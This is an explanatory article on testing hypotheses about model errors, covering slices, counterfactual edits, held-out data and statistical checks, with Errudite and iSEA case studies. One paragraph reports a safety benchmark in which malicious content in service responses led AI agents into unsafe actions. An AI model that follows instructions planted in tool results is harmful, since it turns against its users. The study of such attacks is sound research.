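# Testing suspected causes of model errors before acting on them

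## From a suspected cause to a tested one

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a list of the objects in it or a customer's message into a topic. Developers judge it on an evaluation set, a collection of inputs for which they already know the right outputs. If it gets 80% of them right, they know its accuracy, but not why it got the other 20% wrong. To find out, they read the mistakes, a practice called error analysis. Many ideas for improving a model start there.

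The aim is to find errors with a common cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) separates systematic errors, such as always missing a term that isn't in the program's dictionary, from random ones, such as those caused by novel misspellings. A single fix removes many systematic errors. Random errors have no common cause, and writing a special rule for each one tends to create new errors elsewhere.

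People analyzing model errors usually read only a small sample. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, looked at ten papers with error analyses and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, with an average of 85.5. These samples were often less than 5% of the model's errors. Current advice for products built on large language models is similar in scale. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, tell developers to read and annotate at least 30 traces (full records of individual runs) themselves, to work from a pool of roughly 100, and to sort the failures into categories and count them.

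Reading of this sort is a good source of ideas. What it yields is an error hypothesis: a statement that the model fails more often on a described kind of input, or that it fails because of a named feature. Teams often act on one straight away, at the risk of wasting the effort or making the model worse elsewhere. The alternative is to test it first, in a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Someone reads a sample of the model's errors.
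2. Something recurs in them, and the reader suspects a cause, for instance that the model has trouble with long questions.
3. The reader turns the suspicion into a rule, a description precise enough for a computer to decide which inputs fit it. "Long questions" will not do. "Questions of more than 20 words" will.
4. The computer applies the rule to data that did not suggest it and collects every input that fits, including those the model got right. The analyst checks whether the model really does worse on them.
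5. If it does, the analyst changes the suspected feature in those inputs, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again. This is a counterfactual test.
6. Depending on the results, the team acts on the idea, drops it, or revises it and tests the new version on fresh data.

The rule can be hard to write. A few lines of code can count words, for example, but cannot pick out sarcastic messages. In such cases, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label the examples. This works for almost any description, but the language model mislabels some examples.

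*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly the whole loop. Before the system tests a hypothesis, it fixes the claimed mechanism, the rule for identifying affected inputs, the expected direction of the effect, the statistical test (with the smallest effect that counts) and the grade of evidence required. It then returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive". The design is weaker by default because, unless the user sets aside a separate verification set, the system tests the hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Fixing the test beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result, but reusing the data means the test is not an independent check of the hypothesis.

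### Measuring a slice

A slice is the set of all examples that fit a description, whether the model got them right or wrong. Papers also call it a group or a subpopulation. A slice's error rate is the fraction of its examples that the model gets wrong. Its share of errors is the fraction of all the model's errors that fall in the slice, which Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, a guide to an error-analysis tool, calls "error coverage". The two are easy to confuse and can differ greatly.

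For the question of whether the model does worse on a slice, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use the performance gap. With *D* for the whole dataset and *S* for the slice,

gap(*S*) = (number right in *D* ÷ size of *D*) − (number right in *S* ÷ size of *S*),

which is overall accuracy minus accuracy on the slice. They count a hypothesis as correct only if the gap exceeds a threshold, for example 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Without a threshold, almost any description would pass or fail on a trivial difference.

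In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 messages to a bank by topic and gets 200 wrong. An analyst reads the errors and suspects that the model cannot handle questions, because 120 of the 200 (60%) contain a question mark. But question marks are almost as common across all the messages (580 of 1,000, or 58%), since people often write to banks to ask things.

| Messages | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
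|---|---|---|---|
| With a question mark | 580 | 120 | 20.7% |
| Without | 420 | 80 | 19.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

Messages with question marks account for 60% of the errors, but the analyst couldn't interpret that figure without knowing how common question marks were overall. They appear in 58% of all inputs. Dividing 60 by 58 gives the error rate on these messages relative to the average, about 1.03, so the model fails on them about 3% more often than average. Accuracy is 79.3% on this slice and 80% overall, a gap of 0.7 points.

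If only 240 of the messages had contained a question mark, with the same 120 errors among them, the error rate would be 50% with a question mark and 10.5% without, a gap of 39.5 points. Someone who reads only the errors could see the same 200 messages in both situations.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a real case that closely matches the invented one. They used a safety benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools, to study which channel had carried the malicious content that led agents into unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack succeeded, it had arrived in a response from a service rather than through a local file. That share mostly reflected how the benchmark's makers had built it, rather than a particular weakness for service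 responses, because 225 of the 266 test tasks they had labelled, or 84.6%, delivered the attack that way.

### Three claims about one feature

"Question marks are behind these errors" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

A claim about what causes a model's errors may mean only that the errors share a feature. Counting is enough to establish that. Most of the errors on the bank's messages do contain a question mark, but this gives no reason to change anything.

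The claim that a feature causes errors may mean that the model does worse wherever the feature occurs. Testing this requires looking at successes as well as errors, and comparing error rates with and without the feature on data that did not suggest the idea. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example where the difference is large. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, correctly answered 102 of 160 questions about documents made of linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three table lookups and 7.5% when it took one. The researchers had split the questions beforehand into a discovery set, for choosing patterns, and a holdout set, for checking them. The difference was 67 points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set.

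*GH-ESD* (2025) offers a graded version of the same check. It scores how strongly each example fits the description and looks for errors that become more frequent as the score rises. This suits features such as blur or crowding in a photograph, where any sharp cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

A higher error rate among questions with a certain feature may mean that the feature causes the errors, but even a large and repeatable difference does not establish this, because features often occur together. In the same audit of linked tables, questions that combined three lookups with tables flattened into running text had an error rate of 57.5%, against 29.2% for all the others. A developer who responded by changing the formatting might be fixing the wrong thing, because each of those questions also needed three lookups, and flattened text on its own was not among the patterns that held up. Five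 of the six patterns that did hold up involved the long chain of lookups, and Repantis and colleagues interpret them as one common pattern. They also warn that passing their checks does not establish causality.

Evidence about causes comes from changing the input. In the version of the bank example with 240 question-mark messages, the analyst could delete the question mark from the 120 failures without changing the words, then run the model again. If most of the answers become correct, the question mark was causing those errors. If they stay wrong, a more likely cause is something that tends to accompany question marks, perhaps length or an unusual topic. This test could rule out the punctuation without ruling out the question form, since "Can I close my account" is still a question without its mark. Rewording each message as a statement would test the question form, but it changes more than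 one thing at a time.

A counterfactual test also needs a control in which nothing changes, because some outputs would differ on a second run anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran such a control on 24 agent tasks, with a fixed program choosing the actions in place of a model. They saved each task in the middle of a run, restored it and let it continue without any edit. When the agent's tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run. When the tools failed 20% of the time, 20 differed. The saved copies lacked the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers stored it, all 24 continuations matched the original. If they had edited something before continuing, they could easily have attributed the earlier differences to the edit. The final scores did not differ in any condition, so comparing only scores would not have revealed the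 fault.

They argue more broadly that someone who labels a finished run by reading it cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. That seems right for single inputs as well as for agents, however careful the reader is.

### Old data, new data and chance

Developers usually divide their data into three parts: training data to fit the model, validation data to choose between versions of it, and test data for a final estimate of how well it works. This division protects the final estimate from the effects of training. But someone who forms a hypothesis by reading errors in the test data can no longer use those examples to check it, even though the model never trained on them. Data are held out only with respect to a particular use, and these examples have already been used to form the hypothesis.

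Researchers in other fields call this the difference between exploration (searching data for ideas) and confirmation (testing an idea stated beforehand). *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* warns that the usual statistical tests are no longer valid when the same data are used for both. The analyst chose the pattern because it appeared in those data, so finding it there again does not confirm it.

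One of those tests yields a p-value, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, describe as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model is typically that there is no effect. For the bank's messages, one can shuffle the question-mark labels at random among all 1,000 and count how often the difference is at least 1.6 points in either direction. This happens in about 57% of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.57 and the observed difference is not unusual. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false, and a small p-value does not show that an effect is large.

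A confidence interval is often more useful. It is a range produced by a method whose ranges, over many repeated samples, would include the true value a stated proportion of the time, commonly 95%. For the difference between messages with and without a question mark, the 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to +6.6 points. The data therefore do not support the suspicion about question marks, but they do not rule it out either, because a true difference of five points would also fit them.

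Chance matters more when an analyst picks the most striking of many candidate features. Repantis and colleagues examined 34 candidate features in one analysis of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of tasks on long documents. On the discovery set, error rates differed by at least ten points for 20 of the features, but only one difference was larger than 95% of those the researchers got by shuffling labels. That difference was 36 points on the discovery set and 5 on the holdout set.

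Some of the 20 may still be true, because the check can easily miss a real difference with so few examples. In simulations with samples of about this size, the researchers' main procedure found a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than a tenth of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points or more, depending on the dataset, for the procedure to have a four-in-five chance of finding it. This is a good reason to keep a verdict of "inconclusive".

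### Confirmation bias and overfitting to evaluation data

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. An analyst who suspects that question marks cause errors will notice them in the messages the model got wrong, but may never look at the 460 messages with question marks that it sorted correctly.

Overfitting to evaluation data is a different fault from bias. It happens when people make so many choices based on results from the same examples that the choices fit chance patterns in those examples, and the results look better than they would on new ones. This can happen without anyone believing in a particular explanation. For example, a program that tries a thousand rules on the bank's messages and keeps the one with the largest gap will overfit. A person can be biased even when looking at fresh data for the first time.

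New data will usually expose an overfitted rule, but they help much less against bias if the analyst is free to explain away each message that does not fit. To guard against bias, it is better to write down the rule, and the result that would count against it, before looking at the new data. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also fetch examples that contradict the user's hypothesis, since most now fetch examples similar to the cases that support it. This is a conjecture they did not test.

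The two faults can also combine, as when an analyst tries several ideas, finds one that fits, and reports it as though it had been the original prediction. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people can do this unintentionally, through confirmation bias or hindsight, and that the finding is then less likely to hold up than one predicted in advance.

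## Reading comprehension: was the model distracted by similar names?

In 2019 Wu and colleagues built Errudite, a tool that covers most of this loop for models that process language. They demonstrated it on BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016. BiDAF is long obsolete, but the way they tested ideas about it still applies.

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) describes BiDAF, a network that answers a question about a paragraph by selecting a stretch of its text. The network turns every word into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. It scores the similarity of each question word to each paragraph word, and uses the scores to identify which parts of the paragraph are relevant to the question. It then gives each paragraph word a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it, and returns the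 stretch whose start and end probabilities have the highest product.

BiDAF was trained and tested on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers score answers in two ways. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it matches one that a person gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, from 0% for none to 100% for a perfect answer. BiDAF's exact match score was 68%.

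To find out what went wrong with the rest, Seo and colleagues read 50 errors and sorted them by hand into six categories. In half, the answer had imprecise boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the expected answer was "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% involved complicated or ambiguous syntax, and 14% involved paraphrase. The other three categories had one or two errors each.

There was good reason to suspect similar names, although they are not among the six categories. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a version of BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about quarterback Jeff Dean, who had number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. Across 1,000 questions, such sentences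 lowered BiDAF's average F1 from 75.5% to 34.3%. When the four models they studied most closely went from right to wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

This shows that a distractor can mislead the model. But Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to resemble the questions, and kept the most damaging of up to five for each question. Their result therefore doesn't measure how many of BiDAF's ordinary errors come from names already in the paragraph.

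Four of the ten experts who later tried Errudite independently suspected that many of BiDAF's errors occur when a paragraph contains several things of the type the question asks for. They thought BiDAF can identify the right type but often picks the wrong person or date, for example. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" The paragraph mentions both Murray Gold, who made the 2005 arrangement, and John Debney, who made one in 1996, and BiDAF chose Debney.

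### Writing the suspicion as a query

Wu and colleagues argue that anyone analysing errors should define the suspected cause precisely enough for someone else to apply the definition, count how often it occurs across the whole dataset, including examples the model got right, and test it by changing the input. Errudite supports the first two steps with a small query language. Users can refer to the question (`q`), the paragraph or context (`c`), the correct answer or "ground truth" (`g`) and the model's prediction (`p(m)`), and use functions to extract their properties. For example, `length(q)` gives the number of words in the question, and `ENT(g)` gives the type of named entity in the correct answer, according to an automatic tagger. Users can combine these functions with logical and numerical operators.

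The distractor hypothesis takes five lines. Each condition narrows the set that the earlier ones left.

| Line | Condition | What it keeps | Exact match on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | all questions | 68% |
| 1 | `ENT(g) != ""` | questions whose correct answer is a named entity, such as a person, date or number | 80% |
| 2–3 | `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | those where the paragraph has more words of that entity type than the correct answer has, so that some lie outside it | 79% |
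| 4 | `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | those where the model's answer is of the same type as the correct one | 88% |
| 5 | `f1(m) == 0` | those where the model's answer shares no word with the correct one | 0% |

Wu and colleagues ran such queries on 10,570 validation questions. The full query returned 192 of them, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. Anyone who read these 192 would repeatedly see the model pick the wrong person, date or number, and could easily conclude that the hypothesis was right.

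Line 5, however, selects only wrong answers, so the slice's error rate is 100% regardless of the other lines. The slice can measure the share of errors that meet the other conditions, but it cannot show whether distractors make the model worse. To test that, the analyst has to remove line 5 so that the slice includes correct answers too.

When successes are counted as well as errors, BiDAF correctly answers 79% of the questions with distractors, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer is an entity. Its accuracy on the questions with distractors is 11 points higher than on the whole dataset, because questions with entity answers are easier than average. Wu and colleagues concluded that BiDAF is not particularly worse when distractors are present, and that it is quite accurate (88%) once it has matched the question to the right type.

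The 88% is weak evidence for this. Line 4 depends on the model's own answer, and a correct answer almost always has the correct type. The line therefore removes wrong answers and hardly any right ones, so accuracy has to rise. The size of the rise is more informative. BiDAF gets 21 of every 100 questions with distractors wrong, and a rise from 79% to 88% means that line 4 removes about ten of those errors. So in roughly half of its errors on these questions, BiDAF chose something of another type or of no type, which confusion between similar names cannot explain.

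Another problem with comparing 79% with 80% is that the larger group includes the questions with distractors, which makes the difference look smaller. If they made up nine-tenths of the group, BiDAF would have to get about 89% of the remaining tenth right to bring the average to 80%, and the real difference would be ten points. If they made up half, the difference would be two points. Comparing entity questions with distractors directly to those without would avoid this problem.

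Some evidence suggests that the number of distractors does matter. In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) studied six models, two of them versions of BiDAF, on the same questions and called a question easy if all six got it exactly right. The share of easy questions fell as the number of entities of the answer's type in the paragraph rose. The effect was modest. Among questions with an entity as the answer, this number separated easy questions from the others with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule that checks only whether a distractor is present can easily miss such a trend because it treats one rival name the same as nine.

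Another fault in the rule is that lines 2 and 3 count words in the paragraph, so if the correct name appears twice, the query counts the second mention as a distractor. A computer can apply the rule without ambiguity, but the rule does not quite match what the experts meant.

Rondeau and Hazen had already seen the danger of looking only at failures. They formed hypotheses by reading examples, mainly hard ones, turned each hypothesis into a feature a program could compute, and kept it only if it helped tell easy questions from the rest. A paragraph's school grade level scored only 0.53, although hard-to-read text was an obvious suspect because people struggle with it. The number of question words close to the correct answer scored 0.60. They concluded that the models behave as though they find all candidates of a suitable type and then pick the one with the most question words nearby. The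 work took three to four weeks, mostly spent creating and testing hypotheses, which helps explain why a faster tool seemed worth building.

### Replacing the distractor

The query shows where distractors occur, but not whether they caused the 192 errors. Errudite can test this with rewrite rules, which work like search and replace but can also refer to parts of speech, entity types or the model's answer. Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with "#" in each of the 192 paragraphs and ran the model again. For the Doctor Who question, they replaced "John Debney" with "#" and checked whether BiDAF now returned "Murray Gold".

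| BiDAF's answer after the edit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91 | 48% |
| Changed, but still wrong | 56 | 29% |
| Same place as before, now containing "#" | 45 | 23% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the distractor in the 91 corrected cases. In another 56, BiDAF moved to a different wrong answer, which was almost always another distractor, and they take this too as a sign that distractors confuse the model. In the other 45, BiDAF kept choosing the same place in the text even though it no longer held a person, a date or a number, so the type of word there cannot have caused the choice. The neighbouring words are a more likely cause, which would fit Rondeau and Hazen's account.

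So the distractor hypothesis doesn't describe well where BiDAF is weak, yet it seems to explain many of its individual errors. Both can be true because BiDAF usually answers correctly even when a paragraph contains several names of the same type, so their presence does not predict failure well. When it does fail on such a paragraph, one of the other names may still have caused the error. Some further factor must explain why a rival name causes errors in only a few of these paragraphs.

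Collecting more training paragraphs with several names in them would mostly train BiDAF on something it already does well. Fixing all 192 errors would raise its exact match score only from 68% to about 70%, and fixing the 91 that the edit corrected would add less than one point.

The test is also less conclusive about the 91 than it first appears. Once the wrong answer is removed from the paragraph, BiDAF has to choose something else, and it will get the question right if the correct answer was its second choice for any reason. This would happen even if BiDAF had chosen the wrong answer because of its neighbouring words and not its type. Making the same edit where BiDAF chose something of a different type from the correct answer could separate the two explanations. If about half of those errors also disappeared, similarity of type would explain little of the effect. Wu and colleagues ran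 the rule only on the distracted questions.

Running the test only on errors also means that even a random change to the text can only appear to help, because a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right. Replacing an unrelated word with "#" in the same paragraphs would show how many of the 91 corrections to expect from random changes alone.

### Side effects of edits

Replacing a name with "#" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and BiDAF may respond to that as well as to the missing name. A few of the ten experts worried about such unintended effects. The experts rated rewrite rules 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness on average, against 4.8 for the query language, although Wu and colleagues suspect that the rules were also hard to learn in a single session.

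One expert's test shows how easily an edit can change more than intended. He had noticed that BiDAF did poorly on "why" questions and gave overlong answers to them, and he thought that asking "what" instead might help. His rule replaced "Why" and the verb after it with "What is the reason that", so "Why is Priestley usually given credit" would become the ungrammatical "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit". Of the 151 questions that the rule rewrote, 46 got shorter answers, 6 got longer ones and 99 kept the same answer. F1 improved on 19. The result gives his idea some support, but the lack of improvement on the other questions could be due to either the idea or the broken grammar.

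Edits can also overturn an explanation that looks certain. Asked in what year John Mayow died, BiDAF answered "1641-1679" instead of "1679". Its software had treated the two years as a single word, and Seo and colleagues had classified this error as incorrect preprocessing. Wu and colleagues wrote a query that found 26 errors of the same kind. They also wrote a rule that put spaces around the dash, which applied to 13 of the 26. After the edit, BiDAF answered 4 of the 13 correctly, gave the same answer as before (with the spaces added) to 5, and gave a different wrong answer to 4. The preprocessing fault was real, but fixing it did not correct most of these answers.

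Both people and language models can introduce new problems when they edit examples. *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that rewriting by hand can strengthen misleading patterns already in the data or add new ones, because people tend to make the same few kinds of edit. Partly for this reason, it proposes a method for generating altered examples automatically. Language models work faster than people, but *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that they sometimes return the text unchanged, or negate one statement and leave another that contradicts it. They also often wrote in English when asked for Arabic or Swahili. An unchanged text is especially misleading in a counterfactual test, because the tested model's answer will stay the same and the suspected feature will appear to have no effect.

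The best defence is to check the edited texts. Jia and Liang read 100 cases where their added sentence misled BiDAF, and found only one where the sentence could pass for a real answer to the question. They also tested people on the altered paragraphs. With one randomly chosen sentence added, people's F1 fell from 92.6% to 89.2%, while BiDAF's fell from 75.5% to 45.7%. The added sentences therefore left the questions answerable, and most of BiDAF's drop in F1 came from the model.

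They then retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with such sentences added, which raised its F1 on the original test from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, hardly better than the 34.3% of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the particular false answers it had seen. A counterfactual test can identify a real weakness without showing how to repair it, and a repair needs testing on edits that differ from those used in training.

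### What ten experts meant by the same category

Wu and colleagues also used Errudite's rules to measure how ambiguous hand-made error categories are. They recruited four graduate students and six industry researchers or engineers, each of whom had built between one and six reading-comprehension models. In 90-minute sessions, the participants first tried to reproduce categories from Seo and colleagues' analysis as queries over the whole validation set.

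The participants' slices for "imprecise boundaries" ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors. Yet after looking at examples, they rated their own slices 4.8 out of 5 on average for how closely they matched the published definition. One participant included answers that were off by at most two words at either end, which gave 22.1%. Another included any inexact answer with an F1 above 70%, which gave 13.8%. The second definition includes answers with nearly the right words from elsewhere in the paragraph, which the first participant had deliberately excluded. Both are reasonable readings of "imprecise boundaries", and someone labelling errors by hand would probably never notice that they had chosen one over the other.

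All ten slices were smaller than the 50% that Seo and colleagues had reported. Part of that difference could be due to chance. If 25 errors in a random sample of 50 belong to a category, its true share could plausibly be between about 36% and 64%. Samples this small were normal at the time, and five of the ten papers in Wu and colleagues' survey had used only 50 or 55 errors. But a larger sample would not have made the ten experts agree, because each had already applied a definition to every error.

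The participants were less sure of the category for questions that need several sentences to answer, and rated their slices 2.8. These slices covered 13.5% of errors on average, whereas Seo and colleagues had found one such error in 50. For paraphrase, Wu and colleagues supplied the query themselves, and the participants rated it 3.1. Some thought the category meant that the question and the relevant sentence say the same thing in different words, while others thought it meant that the model's answer paraphrased the correct one. A team trying to fix "paraphrase problems" could therefore spend months on the wrong problem.

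For the rest of the session, the participants explored the model freely while thinking aloud. They reported 2.1 findings each on average and rated their confidence in them at 4.0. Some findings contradicted what they had believed. Those who had suspected distractors tested the idea on numbers, and all of them rejected or revised it after building slices that included BiDAF's successes.

The paper accepts other beliefs on weaker evidence. One participant thought that BiDAF often fails when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question, and the paper treats this as confirmed because such questions account for about 18% of the errors. Rondeau and Hazen's results make the idea plausible, but testing it on BiDAF also requires knowing how often the model answers such questions correctly.

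Errudite can also show that errors come from the data. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph, Wu and colleagues had up to ten human answers for each question and searched for questions with more than five different answers. These questions accounted for 29.9% of a model's errors, and the model did worse the more people disagreed. Wu and colleagues argue that most of these errors should probably not count as errors. Changing the model to fix them would not make sense.

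### What the study left out

The participants wrote their rules on the same validation data that they used to check them, after looking at examples, error rates and charts from it. Nothing in Errudite kept any of the data out of sight. The tool even steered people towards striking patterns. When a user selected some words, it suggested queries and ranked them by

usefulness = error rate ÷ |coverage − 50%|,

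where coverage is the percentage of the dataset that fits the query. The formula favours slices that are both large and full of errors. A user who follows its suggestions is choosing among many candidates partly because their error rates are high in these data, and some of those rates will be high by chance.

This hardly matters for BiDAF's main results, because chance cannot explain the difference between 68% and 80% with thousands of questions in each group. It matters much more for small slices. Another participant, also curious about "why" questions, removed the word "because" from paragraphs and found that BiDAF's answers got worse, but that slice had only 40 questions. With 10,570 questions available, it would have been easy to set half aside and check each finding on them.

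The study also had no control group, so we cannot tell how many false beliefs the ten participants would have dropped in the same 90 minutes with their usual methods instead of Errudite. They rated Errudite 4.9 out of 5 for making findings easier to reach than existing methods do, but they were comparing it with their memory of other work, just after a guided tour of the tool. The study's firmest result is the variation in the boundary slices, which does not depend on such a comparison.

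### What later work took up

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the rules and the edits easier to write. Yang and colleagues, who include Errudite's first author, use a language model to label examples, which can replace a hand-written rule when the suspicion is about meaning. For comparison, they tried to pick out hotel reviews that discuss location using keywords alone. A search for the word "location" found only 5.9% of them, and a longer list of phrases, written after inspecting 30% of the relevant reviews, found 65%. They tested the language-model labelling on four datasets, using 26 slices for which they already knew the correct examples. It found all seven slices on which the models did significantly worse than average, and wrongly flagged one other.

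A better judge does not help if the user has asked for the wrong thing. One researcher in the study asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words such as "she". After seeing these, the researcher realised that he or she was really interested in imbalances of power, and asked for texts about those instead. Such revisions are often necessary, but the researcher had also seen the model's scores on the first slices, so a fair test of the revised idea would need new data.

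*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) makes the edits with a language model trained to write realistic variations of a sentence. Its four authors had earlier built Errudite. Users control what kind of change the model makes and where. This avoids the broken grammar of hand-written rules, but people still have to work out the correct answer for each new sentence. *iSEA* (2022) shows users rules that describe error-prone groups of examples and lets them test rules of their own.

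*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes sentences with grammatical errors, gives contributors instructions for the simplest form of the counterfactual test. When they suspect that a model reports an error in a sentence they wrote for the wrong reason, they correct the error and submit the sentence again. If the model still reports an error, it was not responding to the one they planted.

Comparing failures with successes has spread less evenly. skills.sh's guide *Error Analysis* (2026) tells developers to judge about 100 traces and label every one, including passes, against the categories they have found. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that rechecks earlier records whenever a reviewer adds a new pattern, which should at least make the labels more consistent. But the method in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025)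 still starts from the errors and has a person confirm that those in a group share one pattern.

*PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, also uses a language model to read batches of wrong answers and propose error categories. One category covers failures to interpret figurative language or humour. Ten experts who tried to write a query for that category might disagree about boundaries as widely as Wu and colleagues' participants did.

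## Text classification: rules proposed by a search and checked by a person

With Errudite, a person has to come up with a suspected cause before testing it. *iSEA*, which Yuan, Vig and Rajani built for models that classify text, can generate suspected causes automatically. It searches for words that tend to accompany a model's errors, and a person then decides which of the resulting rules are meaningful.

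The user works in three stages. In the learning stage, the user sees the model's overall accuracy and a list of rules such as "contains *island*", each with the model's error rate on the slice of documents it matches. In the validating stage, the user reads documents from a slice and looks for the reason behind the errors. In the hypothesis testing stage, the user edits a rule or writes a new one and sees how the model does on the documents that match. Users can also group words such as "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy" into a "concept".

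Nobody has to guess in advance where the model is weak, but the program tries far more ideas than a person would, and some of them will look right by chance.

### How the search works

The candidates are single words and phrases of two or three words, along with a few general properties such as the length of the document. The search has five steps:

1. The program trains a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, to predict which documents the model got wrong. Each tree asks at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the document contains "island".
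2. It discards every word that was no use to the forest. This usually leaves fewer than 500.
3. It calculates the model's error rate on the documents that contain each remaining word, and on those that contain particular combinations of words.
4. It keeps a slice if it covers at least 5% of the data and has a higher error rate than the test set as a whole.
5. It calculates a p-value and a 95% confidence interval for each slice. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws documents at random from the slice, putting each one back before drawing the next. The middle 95% of the resulting error rates form the interval.

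To help with validation, iSEA's interface shows SHAP values, which estimate how strongly each word pushed the model towards or away from a class. These values can show that the model relied on a word, but not that it would have been right without that word. iSEA has no equivalent of Errudite's rewrite rules, so users cannot run a counterfactual test in the tool.

### Was the model short of examples?

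Yuan and colleagues demonstrate the tool with two invented users who work on real models and data. The first, Alice, has a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. She trained it on government documents, and it is right 80% of the time on those but only 72% on travel text. She wants to know why.

The top word on her list is "island". It appears in only 15 training examples, so a lack of data looks like a good explanation. She then reads the errors and finds that avoiding one requires knowing that a botanical estate has many flowers, and avoiding another requires knowing that Milos is not in Africa. Avoiding a third requires connecting a financial centre with banks, which the model should have learned from government documents. She looks up "financial" and finds it more than 1,000 times in the training data.

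A shortage of the word therefore cannot explain the third error. This check takes little effort and is a good habit, because "it hasn't seen enough of these" is an easy explanation to accept. But it proves little. A thousand uses of "financial" may include very few that connect financial centres with banks. The 15 examples also don't prove that scarcity caused the "island" errors, since the model may handle many other rare words well. Comparing its error rates on rare and common words across all the travel text would be a better test. Alice instead decides to train the model further on geography, without measuring how much of the eight-point drop geography accounts for.

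The second user, Bob, is a product manager who wants to use a published model that labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The model tends to label tweets containing "isis" as negative, even when they are neutral news reports, and few of its training tweets contain the word. It tends to label tweets containing "kim jong un" as neutral, and none of its training tweets contain that name. A lack of data is supposed to explain both why the model strongly associates "isis" with a label and why it has no such association for "kim jong un". Because this explanation fits opposite results, it needs a more direct test. Bob could replace "isis" in the neutral news reports with the name of a less notorious organisation and see whether the labels change.

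### Why overlapping intervals do not show equal error rates

Bob also checks for gender bias by building one concept each for female, male, and non-binary or plural pronouns. The error rate is higher for tweets with female pronouns, but the three confidence intervals overlap, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the difference is not significant.

Overlap does not show that. Suppose a model gets 30% of 500 tweets wrong in one group and 24% of 500 in another.

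| | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 30% | 26.0% to 34.0% |
| Second group | 24% | 20.3% to 27.7% |
| Difference | 6 points | 0.5 to 11.5 points |

The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. If the true error rates were equal, chance would have to explain the whole six-point difference, for example by making the first rate three points too high and the second three points too low. Both errors together are less likely than either one alone. The right way to compare the rates is therefore to calculate an interval for their difference. In Bob's case, that calculation would also have to account for tweets that contain both "he" and "she", because they belong to both slices.

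Even if that interval included zero, the true error rates could differ, as in the bank example. Yuan and colleagues do add that assessing gender bias rigorously may need further analysis.

### What three engineers made of it

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed three research engineers who specialise in language models, for 45 minutes each. After a tutorial, the engineers analysed the same kind of tweet data while thinking aloud. All three went through the three stages and spent most of their time reading documents. Two of them got ideas from the proposed rules about which words to combine into concepts. Two also found slices where the labels themselves might be wrong, in which case the model may not be at fault.

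These are reasonable signs that people can use the tool, but they don't show that its rules are right. Nobody checked the engineers' conclusions on new data or compared them with those of people using another method. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that three interviews may be too few to generalise from.

One engineer found some rules hard to interpret, such as those with prepositions. Yuan and colleagues reply that words such as "from" and "after" can matter because they express place and time, but that others may be noise. The interface does not help users tell meaningful words from noise.

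### How many rules would pass by chance

If none of the 500 words is related to the model's errors, testing each one at a 5% threshold will still flag about 25 of them on average. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, calculate that even eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false discovery (1 − 0.95⁸).

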